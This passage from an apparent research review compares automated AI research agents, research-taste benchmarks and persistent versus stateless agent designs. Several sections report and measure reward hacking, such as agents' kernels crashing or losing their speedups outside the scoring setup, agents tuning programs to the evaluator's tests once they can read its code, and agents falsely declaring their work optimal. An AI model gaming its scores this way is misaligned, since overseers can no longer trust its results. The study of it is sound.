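Hidden grading changed which rewrites survived. In three runs, about a quarter of the rewrites that the system graded and rejected had beaten the current best on the public score, so a loop that used that score would have preferred them. Some may have exploited the public tests, and others may have been lucky, since many of the differences were no larger than the usual variation between runs.

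Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking separately, on a kind of task the search had not used. Each agent had to speed up kernels and was scored by timing each kernel on its own. The researchers then ran the kernels in programs that train real models. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel had looked at least slightly faster on its own but then crashed or lost more than half of its speedup. The original agent hacked the reward in 55% of 38 cases, the final agent in 32%, and Weco's human-designed agent in 39%.

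This is a fall from 21 cases to 12, which is close to what chance alone might produce. The final agent and the human-designed one differ by only three cases. The definition also includes kernels that failed for innocent reasons, because it is based on results and not on why the agent wrote the code. There was no comparison run without hidden grading, so we can't tell whether hidden grading caused the fall. Srikanth and colleagues say they can't identify which rewrites were responsible.

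A private grade also becomes less reliable with use. AIDE²'s outer loop was given the grades of earlier versions and kept the best of 100, so the winning grade probably included some luck. If a bad rewrite wins by luck, every later rewrite builds on it. The researchers therefore tested the final agent on four benchmarks that the search had not used, and it beat the original agent on all of them. On one of them, ALE-Bench, it scored 1,790, compared with 1,536 for the original and 1,511 for the human-designed agent. On FML-Bench, a set of 18 machine-learning research tasks, it scored 19.9%, compared with 15.0% for the original, but this was almost the same as the human-designed agent's 19.6%.

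Cost kept Srikanth and colleagues from determining whether an improved agent is also better at making further improvements. They put an agent from halfway through the run in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-designed one. Over three runs each, the improved agent's average grade was 0.780 and the human-designed agent's was 0.782. They called the result inconclusive and said more runs would be too expensive.

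Anthropic reports, in an account of its automated alignment researchers, that allowing unlimited submissions to a scoring system made reward hacking worse. Limiting submissions suppressed the hacking only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and found the same tricks.

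### What an agent could change

By the sample-size formula, confirming a gain half the size of the noise takes 63 runs per method, whether the idea came from a person, a search loop or an agent that has worked on the project for a year. Whatever the source, gains can also disappear in larger models, and comparisons still need fair tuning. Reward hacking affects all three as well. AlphaEvolve's search loop, for example, produced prompts that crashed the server.

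Ordinary code in the harness can still reduce the number of runs a research system needs, for example by pairing seeds, staging the budget or dropping hopeless candidates early. In the GEAR experiment, the fixed program did slightly better than the agent that managed the population by following instructions. GEAR-Evolve did better still, but its agent made only six edits to the managing program, mostly to stop it from combining closely related programs. Once an agent has made such repairs, a search loop can use the improved program without the agent.

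An agent could have a larger advantage in deciding what to test. Suppose that 1% of a system's ideas work and that each gets a two-sided test with 80% power at the 5% level. Out of 1,000 ideas, about eight good ones and 25 useless ones will pass as improvements, so only about a quarter of the accepted ideas work. If better judgement raises the share of good ideas to 10%, the same number of runs yields about 80 good ones and 23 useless ones. A system that could predict results without running the experiments would need even fewer runs. Either kind of judgement would save a great deal of computing power. A persistent agent might acquire it through long experience, but a bounded service might also acquire it from the records of past experiments.

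## Can choosing research directions be delegated to a bounded tool?

Choosing research directions takes what researchers call research taste, the ability to judge in advance which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says people are better at this than the company's models, at least for now.

Taste is made up of several abilities, which a project needs at different times. Each one can be turned into a question that a service answers once before stopping. For the job of making a small language model train faster, the questions might look like this:

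| Ability | A bounded question | What someone else still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | "Rank these five ways to make training cheaper by what three months on each would save." | Write the list, and decide that cheaper training is the aim |
| Choosing an approach | "Which of these 20 changes to the program should run first?" | Think of the changes |
| Predicting a result | "How likely is this change to save at least five seconds?" | Specify the experiment and the threshold |
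| Knowing when to stop | "After these 30 results, should the project go on?" | Notice that it is time to ask, and find something better to do |

Even a perfect ranking of research ideas doesn't help if none of them is good. If one idea in a hundred is good, a list of five has a 5% chance of including at least one good idea (1 − 0.99⁵). If one in ten is good, the chance is 41%.

Surprises are harder to handle this way. Suppose an engineer tests a new rule for adjusting parameters and finds that it saves no time, but that the trained model keeps its accuracy when she compresses it to a quarter of its size. That may be more useful than a small speed-up, but a service that ranks speed-ups isn't designed to report it. Someone has to read the result with the wider purpose in mind and change the question. frmsaul (2026) makes a similar point about safety research in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*: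 AI systems can take over tasks that consist of improving a metric, but people still have to decide which metrics are worth improving. A harness could do part of this by asking a model, after every batch of results, whether the aim still makes sense. So far, researchers have mostly tested how well models answer such questions, and much less whether they can tell which question to ask.

### Choosing between proposals

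In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can choose between proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart with strong confidence, and the model has to pick the one that researcher preferred.

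The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another safety researcher would agree with the labels 77% of the time. With so few pairs, guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance. The other models did no better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of agents.

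Part of the failure comes from how the models interpret the task. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. The instructions said not to judge a proposal by how well it answered its question, but the models' written reasons suggest that they often did. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Developers can fix this kind of error by changing what the harness shows the model.

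Models did not do clearly worse than people in a test of choosing a project's next step. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) uses 80 pairs of possible next steps built from 19 machine-learning papers. In each pair, one step came from the paper's own authors and the other from a similar paper. Eight models saw each project's goal and results, then the two steps in both orders. They chose the authors' step both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from random choice, and the alternative both times in 15.0% to 36.2%.

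Ten human participants, who saw each pair in only one order, chose the authors' direction 61.1% of the time. Scored the same way, the best model would have chosen it at least 67.5% of the time. The comparison is rough because people saw only 23 of the pairs, and Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' choice as correct. The models also tended to disagree with the authors on the same pairs. At least four of the eight models consistently chose the alternative on 24 of the 80 pairs, and many of these choices favoured scaling a method up or applying it more widely. Asking several models for a second opinion may therefore add less than it seems to.

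### Writing the list

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had models propose experiments as well as rank them. Six models received seven recent papers on language processing, with their code, and proposed five small experiments for each paper. Each model did this once alone and once as a team of several copies of itself. For each experiment, the model set a threshold, gave the probability that the result would pass it, and ranked the experiment against the other four. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, regardless of rank, and three language models judged the results.

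The judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. On one paper, the four larger models, working alone and in teams, proposed the same experiment first all eight times. Models can therefore fill a list with worthwhile experiments, but many of these are obvious.

The models' first choices matched the judges' favourites more often than random picks would. But Kanke could not show that these choices were better than the experiment each model had written first. One possible reason is that a model tends to write its best idea first, so ranking the list afterwards adds little. The study had only 83 lists, so it could also have missed a modest advantage. The judges were also language models, so the result depends on their taste too.

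*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals written by AI agents with the papers human researchers published in the same four areas in 2026. The agents were given the areas' literature up to the end of 2025. Papers in one field overlap only partly, so the researchers used the overlap among the human papers as the human level. The proposals' overlap with the human papers was about 26% of that level in the literature cited and 18% in ideas. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not bring them close to the human level.

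The proposals shared problems and motivations with human papers much more often than they shared concrete approaches. Overlap with human papers is a questionable measure of taste, because researchers follow fashions and an idea nobody pursued may be better than the ones they chose. To check this, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals and papers without knowing which was which. The experts rated the models' proposals below the papers, with the widest gap on expected success, and proposals with no human counterpart did worst. The models included lightweight ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the best models might do better.

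In political science, models had more trouble choosing a question than designing a study to answer it. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked 19 models for studies of American politics and compared them with condensed papers by James Snyder, a leading scholar in the field. Graders preferred the research designs of almost all the frontier models released in 2026 to Snyder's, but they mostly found his questions more valuable. This result may differ from the one in machine learning because a reader can often tell from the description whether a political study separates cause from coincidence, while someone usually has to try a machine learning approach to find out whether it works.

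### Predicting the result

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a bounded tool can supply part of research taste. Its dataset contains 11,488 pairs of ideas built from public leaderboards for language-processing tasks. For each pair, a model reads the research goal and a description of each idea that omits the results, then predicts which idea scored higher.

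After training on these pairs, a model with 8 billion parameters picked the winner 77.1% of the time. GPT-5, a much larger general model without this training, scored 61.1%. The smaller model is clearly a service, because it takes in three pieces of text, outputs a label and stops. Before training it scored 30% or less, which is worse than guessing, so some of its improvement probably came from learning to answer in a consistent way. The comparison with GPT-5 is therefore more informative than the comparison with its own earlier score. A version that explained its reasoning before answering scored 71.35%.

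A laboratory that could test only one of eight ideas could have the model choose it through a knockout tournament, in which the best idea would have to win three matches. With this accuracy and independent errors, the model would pick the best idea 46% of the time (0.771³), compared with 23% at GPT-5's accuracy and 12.5% for a random pick. In practice the advantage over chance is likely to be smaller, because a description that misleads the model in one match will probably mislead it in the next.

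The pairs were also easier than many real choices, because Mule and colleagues left out pairs whose scores were close together. Every idea came from a leaderboard, so the data contain few of the ideas that failed before anyone published them. The main test covers the same period as the training data. The team also tested 705 newer pairs from fields outside language processing and 1,750 pairs that another group had assembled, and they report that the skill carried over.

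Predicting the size of a result is harder. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier experiments in each project and their scores. It divided each error by the typical change from one score to the next. Always predicting the last score gave an error of 0.61, and noise alone accounted for at least 0.21. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors, and their error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year.

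A forecast can also be wrong because of how the model framed the question. In Kanke's study, four proposals tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. The judges read all four results as support for the idea, but only three of the forecasts passed. Those three used a threshold of 5 percentage points, while the fourth used 8. A system that dropped every idea whose forecast failed would have dropped the fourth proposal.

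### Steering a project and stopping it

Models do much better when they can learn from their own experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 models eight new AI research problems, on subjects such as choosing training data. Each model could only describe experiments and read reports on them. A fixed coding agent wrote and ran the programs, so the models' programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 processor. At least two human experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt served as the baseline.

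The researchers measured taste by how much computation it saved. If the expert needs 20 hours of computation to reach a score and the model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost about $282 each, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

Opus 5.5 worked here as a task-bounded agent. People chose the problem and how to score it, and Opus 5.5 chose its own experiments for up to five days and then stopped. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.84 when a separate agent did the coding and 0.80 when it wrote its own code. This is some evidence against Ngo's doubt that one service could hold the overall understanding while another carried out the work, though the uncertainty is wide enough that the two setups could still differ by a sizeable amount.

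The models succeeded by choosing well among known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found no structural components that were new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either.

A service can also give advice in the middle of someone else's project. Anthropic looked through sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments when the researcher had gone off course. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better next step. It chose the model's step 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for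 Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Anthropic chose moments when the person had made a poor choice, so 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers. Even an arbitrary suggestion would sometimes beat a step that led nowhere. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative because the models were tested on the same moments. In a live project, though, nobody knows which moments to ask about. A harness could query the model at every step, but Anthropic's test did not measure how often the model would divert a researcher who was on the right track.

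Even strong models seem weak at knowing when to stop. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, the best human experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed or gave up on an idea partway through.

MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a less structured test, in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents completed the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The researchers who had written the papers scored the agents' work 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues attribute these results partly to the agents' poor judgement of what was good enough to publish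 and their ineffective backtracking when an approach failed. Two projects provide only early evidence, but the agents fell short even though people had already chosen the questions.

A harness can impose some of the missing discipline. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Under this rule, the model often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning an experiment. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, but the 95% interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no improvement.

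### What a persistent agent would fix

The results may be weak because models lack the skill. Mule and colleagues' comparison supports this explanation. GPT-5 and the small trained model read the same descriptions, and the small model did much better, so the descriptions contained useful information that training had taught it to use. More reasoning can also help, as Fable 5 scored 48% on TASTE when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned at length. Developers can train a service or let it reason for longer without making it persistent.

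The human labels are also noisy. Before the discussions and filtering, Baig and colleagues' researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. The 92 pairs in the final test are much cleaner, and a short calculation gives an idea of how much noise remains. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that each researcher picks it with probability a, and that they make mistakes independently. Two researchers then agree with probability

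a² + (1 − a)².

Setting this to 0.77 gives a ≈ 0.87, so a perfect judge would match the labels 87% of the time. A judge that matches them 60% of the time picks the better proposal about 64% of the time. This noise therefore lowers Fable 5's measured accuracy by only about four points.

The calculation fails if the researchers share mistaken beliefs, in which case a model that disagrees with them might be right. Experts' opinions of untested ideas can be misleading. Kanke cites studies by Si and colleagues in which experts rated models' ideas as more novel than human ones, but that advantage disappeared once researchers carried out the ideas. There may be no stable standard for choosing a question, since Hall and Myers found no consistent agreement among their human graders. Using a persistent agent would not make the labels less noisy. Labels based on results, like Mule and colleagues', avoid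 much of the problem.

Missing context is a more promising reason to want persistence. Someone who has worked on a project for a year knows things that a two-page proposal leaves out. But extra reading has helped little in the tests so far. Kanke compared each agent, which had searched the literature and worked out five proposals, with a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the proposals. The agent's forecasts and first choices were not measurably better. In Zhong and colleagues' study, giving agents a map of the field or other agents' proposals changed the variety of their ideas much more than their similarity to human research. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* pointed out that the researchers, unlike the models, could discuss and revise their judgements. A harness could arrange such a discussion between several copies of a model.

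None of these studies gave a model months of a project's history. Anthropic came closest by giving a model the record of a session, and that model gave useful advice despite having no memory of its own.

Models may also need feedback from their own experiments. This could explain why models judge untested proposals at close to chance on TASTE, while the best model beats experts on TasteVal, though the two tests differ in many other ways. Jaffe and Sherburn varied the feedback directly by hiding the validation data and the scoring method on four of their problems. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, even though it built its own tests in almost every run. With only four problems, the drop was not statistically significant. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, found that starting agents from experienced researchers'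 ideas did not improve their results when benchmarks could score each attempt, which suggests that fast feedback can make up for a weak starting point.

A task-bounded agent can get this kind of feedback within its task, but feedback on the choice of a problem can take months. A persistent agent could connect the choice with the outcome, but it would learn slowly. In a laboratory that finishes 20 projects a year, it would see 20 outcomes a year, while Mule and colleagues trained their service on more than 10,000 comparisons from across a field. However, the agent would know which projects people abandoned and why, which leaderboards don't show. A service could learn from those failures too, but only if someone had recorded them.

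## Does a long project need a persistent agent or only persistent records?

Anyone who takes over a months-long research project needs the code, the results, a record of failed attempts, the reasons behind past decisions and the plan for what comes next. If a system can write all of this down, a fresh session can continue where the last one stopped, so no agent has to last as long as the project. Anything that exists only in the agent that did the work is lost when that agent ends.

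| What has to last | How to store it | What the record often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Every version, with its history | Very little |
| Results | Scores, settings and logs | Conditions that nobody thought to record |
| Failed attempts | The change and what happened | Whether the idea was bad or the code had a bug |
| Reasons | Notes | Whatever seemed too minor or too obvious to write |
| Plans | A list of next steps | Why the other options looked worse |

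Software can save code and results automatically. Passing on the items in the other rows depends on a writer guessing what a later reader will need, and on the reader finding what was written.

*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which coding agents work for hours or days and share a folder of past attempts, notes and reusable procedures. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) traces one idea through a run in which four such agents wrote a compiler for the programming language Lua. In attempt 89, an agent added some number formats, which raised the best score from 82.97 to 83.52, and left a note about the change. Later, a program from another line of development took the lead. It lacked those formats, and the best program went without them for 33 attempts, until a different agent reread the old notes, noticed the gap and rebuilt the feature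 from its description. The score rose from 88.46 to 89.01. The note had preserved the idea, but the system had no way to check whether the leading program still contained it.

### One long conversation

A persistent agent's own memory is the text of its conversation, which the harness sends back to the model at every step. If each step adds *a* tokens, then over *n* steps the model reads about

a × n(n + 1)/2 tokens.

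If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the model reprocesses all the earlier text in its session at every step, one session of 400 steps processes about 80 million tokens. Eight sessions of 50 steps, each starting from a 5,000-token summary, process about 12 million. Caching reduces the difference in cost. The provider stores the model's calculations for text it has already processed, and OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price to reuse them with GPT-5.5.

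Long sessions can also make an agent less productive. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared sessions of up to 100 million tokens with starting over many times and keeping the best result. Results improved faster in the long sessions at first but more slowly later, so several shorter sessions can beat one long session with the same total budget.

In one extreme CORAL run that Zhang and colleagues examined, agents optimising a kernel for a graphics processor made their last improvement after 231 million tokens. They then repeatedly declared their programs optimal while the run continued to its limit of one billion tokens. They used no tools in 98% of the last 1,500 sessions. CORAL restarts a stalled agent by resuming its old conversation, so each agent started again from the point where it had decided to stop.

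In *SwarmResearch*, Virk, Edds and colleagues (2026) argue that a history full of small refinements makes an agent less likely to switch to a different approach. In their system, a long-running agent called the Shepherd reads summaries of all the work and launches short-lived search agents. Some, called Explorers, start with an empty conversation and see only the code and a short log of the attempts that led to it. Others, called Optimizers, inherit the whole conversation of the agent whose program they are refining. The Shepherd chooses each agent's starting program but is instructed not to suggest specific ideas, because it too can get stuck on one family of ideas.

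SwarmResearch beat CORAL on ten of 15 optimisation problems, tied on two and lost on three, with one run of each system per problem. Virk and colleagues also gave SwarmResearch, CORAL and autoresearch about 12 hours to speed up speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a large model checks them. SwarmResearch's program generated text 4.58 times as fast as ordinary decoding, CORAL's 2.26 times and autoresearch's 1.80 times. SwarmResearch's biggest gain came from processing several texts at once, which a search agent tried after restarting from the original program. The final programs from the other two systems don't do this, but existing software does, so the idea was not new. SwarmResearch's program also answered fewer test questions correctly than ordinary decoding (60.6% against 65.8%).

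Long-running agents can still do very well. Anthropic has published an exercise in making a small program run in as few processor cycles as possible. The best known result was 1,363 cycles. A single CORAL agent reached 1,350, and four agents sharing their records reached 1,103. When Qu and colleagues stopped the single agent from writing notes and procedures, it reached only 1,601. So even agents that keep their own conversations depend on written records.

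### Fresh workers and stored results

Zhang and colleagues made every agent in their system, SLA, stateless. An agent's conversation ends with its session, and nothing in it carries over unless the harness has stored it. The harness holds the research state, mainly the candidate programs and their measured results, and uses it to build a new prompt for each session. The work proceeds in rounds:

1. The harness gives an agent called the Advisor the task, the best program so far and a summary of recent results, grouped by approach. The summary separates changes that ran but didn't help from changes that crashed, because a crash is weak evidence against an idea.
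2. The Advisor assigns a specific experiment to each of three Workers, and its session ends.
3. Each Worker sees its assignment, its own latest program and the outcome of its last trial. It can't see the other Workers' files or the full history.
4. The Worker edits the program and stops. A separate evaluator scores the result, and the harness keeps any improvement to that Worker's program, even if another Worker has a better one.
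5. After three trials per Worker, a fresh Advisor session reads an updated summary.

The harness enforces this by deleting saved sessions between trials and restricting which files a Worker can open.

The assignments are meant to prevent duplicated work, which shared notes often fail to do. In another CORAL run, two agents added the same feature to the same program within two minutes of each other. One of them then posted a note claiming the next feature. The other had last checked the notes before the claim appeared, and built that feature too.

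Zhang and colleagues compared SLA with CORAL, SwarmResearch and EvoX, a program-search system that also evolves its own search rules. On Anthropic's exercise, every run had one billion tokens:

| System | Cycles with GPT-5.5, average of three runs (± standard deviation) | Cycles with Claude Opus 4.8, one run |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 1,350 ± 134 | 1,130 |
| EvoX | 1,343 ± 4 | 1,153 |
| SwarmResearch | 1,276 ± 134 | 1,243 |
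| SLA | 1,112 ± 9 | 1,039 |

With GPT-5.5, all three SLA runs finished ahead of all nine runs of the other systems. SLA matched SwarmResearch's final average using 67.9 million tokens, 93% fewer than the 986.3 million SwarmResearch needed. The Advisor used 0.24% of SLA's tokens, while the Shepherd used 8.4% of SwarmResearch's. With Opus 4.8, SLA matched CORAL's final result using 84% fewer tokens.

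Most of the other comparisons rest on single runs:

| Test | Tokens per run | Runs per system or version | Result for SLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four software projects | 700 million | 1 | 4.95 points ahead of the best rival, on average |
| Three graphics-processor kernels | 500 million | 1 | Scores 5.5% higher, on average |
| One cryptography problem | 200 million | 1 | 59.5 points against 58.0 |
| Removing one part of SLA partway through a run | 100 million more | 3 from each starting point | Less progress in every comparison |
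| Removing Worker isolation for a whole run | 1 billion | 1 | 224 cycles worse |

A lead based on one run per system can easily be luck. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of Workers on one of the software projects, converting a Dart program to Haskell, and single runs with one, three, seven and 15 Workers scored 14.8, 45.2, 18.1 and 38.1. This irregular pattern suggests that runs differ a lot by chance, and SLA led on that project by only 6.7 points. SLA's first place on every task is more convincing. On the four software projects, it was behind the best rival after a quarter of the budget, so a shorter test would have favoured other systems.

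The results for rival systems may also understate what they can do. Zhang and colleagues ran CORAL once, with Opus 4.8, and it reached 1,130 cycles. Qu and colleagues had reached 1,103 cycles (fewer is better) with four CORAL agents and the older Opus 4.6.

To find out why SLA did well, Zhang and colleagues saved the research state at two points in a run and continued from each with one part removed. Without Worker isolation, each Worker could read the full history and the other Workers' current programs. After another 100 million tokens, this version was 11 cycles behind the complete system from one starting point and 5 behind from the other. Over a full run of one billion tokens, the gap was 224 cycles. They conclude that the harm from giving Workers too much to read builds up over time. This is plausible, but the 224-cycle gap is between one run and an average of three, and runs of other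 systems on this task often differed by more than 100 cycles.

Removing the Advisor's assignments reduced progress over the next 100 million tokens by 10% to 84%, depending on the task and starting point. In one run without assignments, all three Workers added the same text-decoding feature, and none improved the score.

As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, these tests change what each agent sees but not whether it keeps its conversation. Every version used stateless agents. The EvoX results also suggest that fresh sessions alone don't explain SLA's lead. In this comparison, EvoX started a fresh coding agent for every new program, yet with GPT-5.5 it averaged only about seven cycles better than CORAL, which used persistent agents. Much of SLA's advantage probably comes from how it chooses what each session reads and does.

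### Directing, proposing and judging

*Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu et al., 2026) divides the decisions in a program search into directing, proposing and judging, and tests how much control a coding agent should have over each. Directing means choosing which earlier programs to build on, which lessons to keep and when to change approach. Proposing means writing the next program, and judging means deciding whether it is valid and how well it scores. In the paper's system, EvoTrias, the agent has full control only over proposing. Ordinary software directs most of the search using fixed formulas, and a private evaluator judges the programs. When the search stalls, the software calls a separate short-lived agent to suggest new directions.

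Having an autonomous agent propose changes lets the system take on jobs too large for a single model call. Ai and colleagues used EvoTrias to improve part of OR-Tools, a Google package of about 680,000 lines of code for solving scheduling and similar problems. Before proposing anything, an agent had to read the code and work out which functions to change. After 50 rounds, the solver scored 13.2% higher on 300 test problems. The same agent raised the score by only 4.6% when it refined its own patch for 50 rounds without EvoTrias.

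Ai and colleagues then tested a version in which the agent that wrote each program also directed the work. The agent chose the program's starting point, decided which lessons to share and could read the full history. The researchers ran both versions three times on each of two tasks, packing circles into a square and filtering noise from a signal.

| Measure | Software directs | Coding agent directs |
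|---|---|---|
| Circle-packing score | 2.634 | 2.625 |
| Signal-filtering score | 0.760 | 0.639 |
| Tokens per run | 26–28 million | 33 million |
| Initial approaches still in use, out of four | 3.7–4.0 | 1.0–1.7 |
| Shared notes per run | 4–16 | 35–45 |

The agents narrowed the search too early. In all six runs that they directed, but in none of the six that software directed, the final program descended from the approach that had scored best at the start. About 90% of the agents' notes came from attempts that had changed the score by less than 2%, and every later agent could read those notes. The history also kept growing, so by the end of a run the agents used 1.7 to 1.9 times as many tokens on each program as they had near the beginning.

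The difference in signal filtering is large compared with the variation between runs, but the difference in circle packing is not. The agents that directed the search also had more to read, so the test changed two things at once. It doesn't test persistence, since both versions used a fresh agent for each program. The prompt let the agents choose the search strategy, so better instructions might have prevented some of the narrowing.

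SLA's Advisor is a model, so SLA's results are evidence against the broader conclusion that models can't direct a search. But in both SLA and EvoTrias, the component that chooses the direction doesn't write the programs. A model that has just spent an hour on one approach may be a poor judge of whether to continue with it.

Ai and colleagues tested what happens when agents can read the evaluator's code, which gives them less control than scoring their own work. They ran EvoTrias and two versions of CORAL on signal filtering, three times each with access and three times each without. On average, access raised the score on the original tests by 0.093, but on new kinds of signal by only 0.009. With EvoTrias, the original score rose from 0.733 to 0.803 and the score on new signals fell from 0.741 to 0.721. One program recognised the five types of signal in the original tests and used a separately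 tuned filter for each.

### Persistent agents that run their own experiments

Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) got good results from persistent agents in *AgenticEvolve*. Like AlphaEvolve, their system divides the search into islands, but each island has one agent that runs it throughout the search. The agent chooses which program to build on and can run up to ten experiments before submitting a program for official scoring. They tested the system on packing items into bins and scheduling jobs in a factory, with three inexpensive models and five runs for each combination.

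In bin packing, AgenticEvolve's programs used 3.4–4.5% more bins on average than a theoretical minimum, depending on the model. Programs from OpenEvolve, which makes one model call per program, used 5.5–6.1% more than the minimum. AgenticEvolve also had the best average in factory scheduling with every model.

Peng and colleagues then ran the same persistent agents without letting them experiment. These agents exceeded the minimum number of bins by 5.5–6.3%, and their results did not differ significantly from OpenEvolve's on either task with any model. A continuous conversation by itself produced no clear gain, although five runs may be too few to detect a modest advantage.

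In one run, an agent generated 400 sequences of items and measured where the standard packing rule wasted space. 58% of the waste was in bins with less than 20 units of room left, too little for any item to fit. The agent built a new rule from these measurements and tuned it on its own sequences, all before its first submission. A task-bounded agent with the same tools could have done this work.

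Some of AgenticEvolve's "persistent" agents were a series of sessions connected by notes. When a conversation comes close to filling the model's context window, AgenticEvolve prompts the agent to write a handoff for "a successor", covering what failed and why, what the experiments established, the current hypothesis and the next step. A new conversation then starts from the handoff and the saved programs. This happened 25 times, in 15 of the 30 runs.

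AgenticEvolve weakens the argument that long conversations cost too much. Caching covered 99% of the input tokens, and Peng and colleagues report average costs of $0.60 to $4.48 per run. But these searches were much smaller than SLA's, with at most 90 submissions each.

### Is the whole system a persistent agent?

SLA's Workers are task-bounded agents whose sessions end with the trial. The Advisor is closer to a service, because it receives a summary, returns a set of assignments and stops. It is a working example of the bounded coordinator that Drexler's model needs.

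Together, though, these short sessions behave much like one long-running researcher, as they did in Chen and colleagues' sequential search. On Anthropic's exercise, an SLA run with GPT-5.5 worked this way for about 39 hours. The Advisor's instructions include the line "Reset means fresh reasoning from measured state, not amnesia." Within one task, SLA as a whole keeps its own history and decides what to try next, as a persistent research agent would. But it can't change the task. People chose the program and the quantity to improve, and the Advisor has no authority to decide that something else would be more useful.

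How far such a system acts as a persistent planner depends partly on what the harness stores. SLA stores mostly programs and measurements, so a new Advisor session continues an approach only if the evidence again makes it look worthwhile. AgenticEvolve's handoffs also include a hypothesis and a next step, so an intention can outlast the conversation in which it arose. Passing the Advisor's long-term plans from one session to the next would have the same effect in SLA. EvoTrias makes most of the choices that span rounds by formula, so it is closer to a search loop in which task-bounded agents write the candidates.

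External memory gives people more control in either case. They can read it, restore an earlier version or change what the next session sees. Zhang and colleagues note that no SLA agent can carry a plan or a malicious instruction forward in its own conversation. A program passed between sessions could still contain such an instruction in a comment, so the prompts tell agents to treat comments as untrusted. Anyone monitoring the system would have to check the candidate programs as well as the notes.

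### What the notes leave out

Experienced researchers have tacit knowledge that they cannot fully put into words, such as a sense that a result looks wrong. A persistent agent that acquired something similar would be hard to replace. In the systems described here, however, the model's parameters stay fixed during a run, so whatever an agent learns from the project has to be in its conversation or in files. A harness could save all of that text. Selecting what a later session should read is harder, but a persistent agent has the same problem when it summarises a full conversation.

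Training the model during the project would change this. Zhang and colleagues mention two systems, ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover, that update a model's parameters while it works on a problem. What the model learns this way may not appear in any note. Developers could still save the updated parameters and load them into a fresh session, so the knowledge would not depend on keeping one agent running. But people can't read parameters the way they read notes, so they would lose much of the control that external memory gives them.

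People also seem to learn from long projects in a way that current agents don't. *When Agents Slow Down* compares agents with human entrants in programming contests. In one contest, the agents levelled off within runs of up to 72 hours, while the top ten people kept improving for days and overtook them. The paper treats this as evidence of continual learning. This doesn't show that agents need longer conversations, since these agents slowed down despite having long ones.

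None of these experiments lasted for months. Even SLA's slowest run on Anthropic's exercise, with a single Worker, took about four days. All the tasks had automatic scores, which made the records much easier to keep. Because an evaluator tested every program, SLA can separate ideas that failed from code that crashed. EvoTrias uses changes in the score to decide which attempts deserve a note. In an open-ended project without a fixed score, someone would have to judge which results matter before recording them. A later session with only the note "this direction looks unpromising" would have no number to check, so it would have to rely on the note or repeat the work.

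## What have autonomous research agents achieved that bounded systems have not?

Agents that choose their own experiments have outperformed people on some AI research problems for which people first supplied an automatic score. They have done badly on open questions with no score. A search loop can also work on a scored problem, so the successes don't by themselves show that letting agents choose their experiments was necessary.

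### Inventing methods for a fixed score

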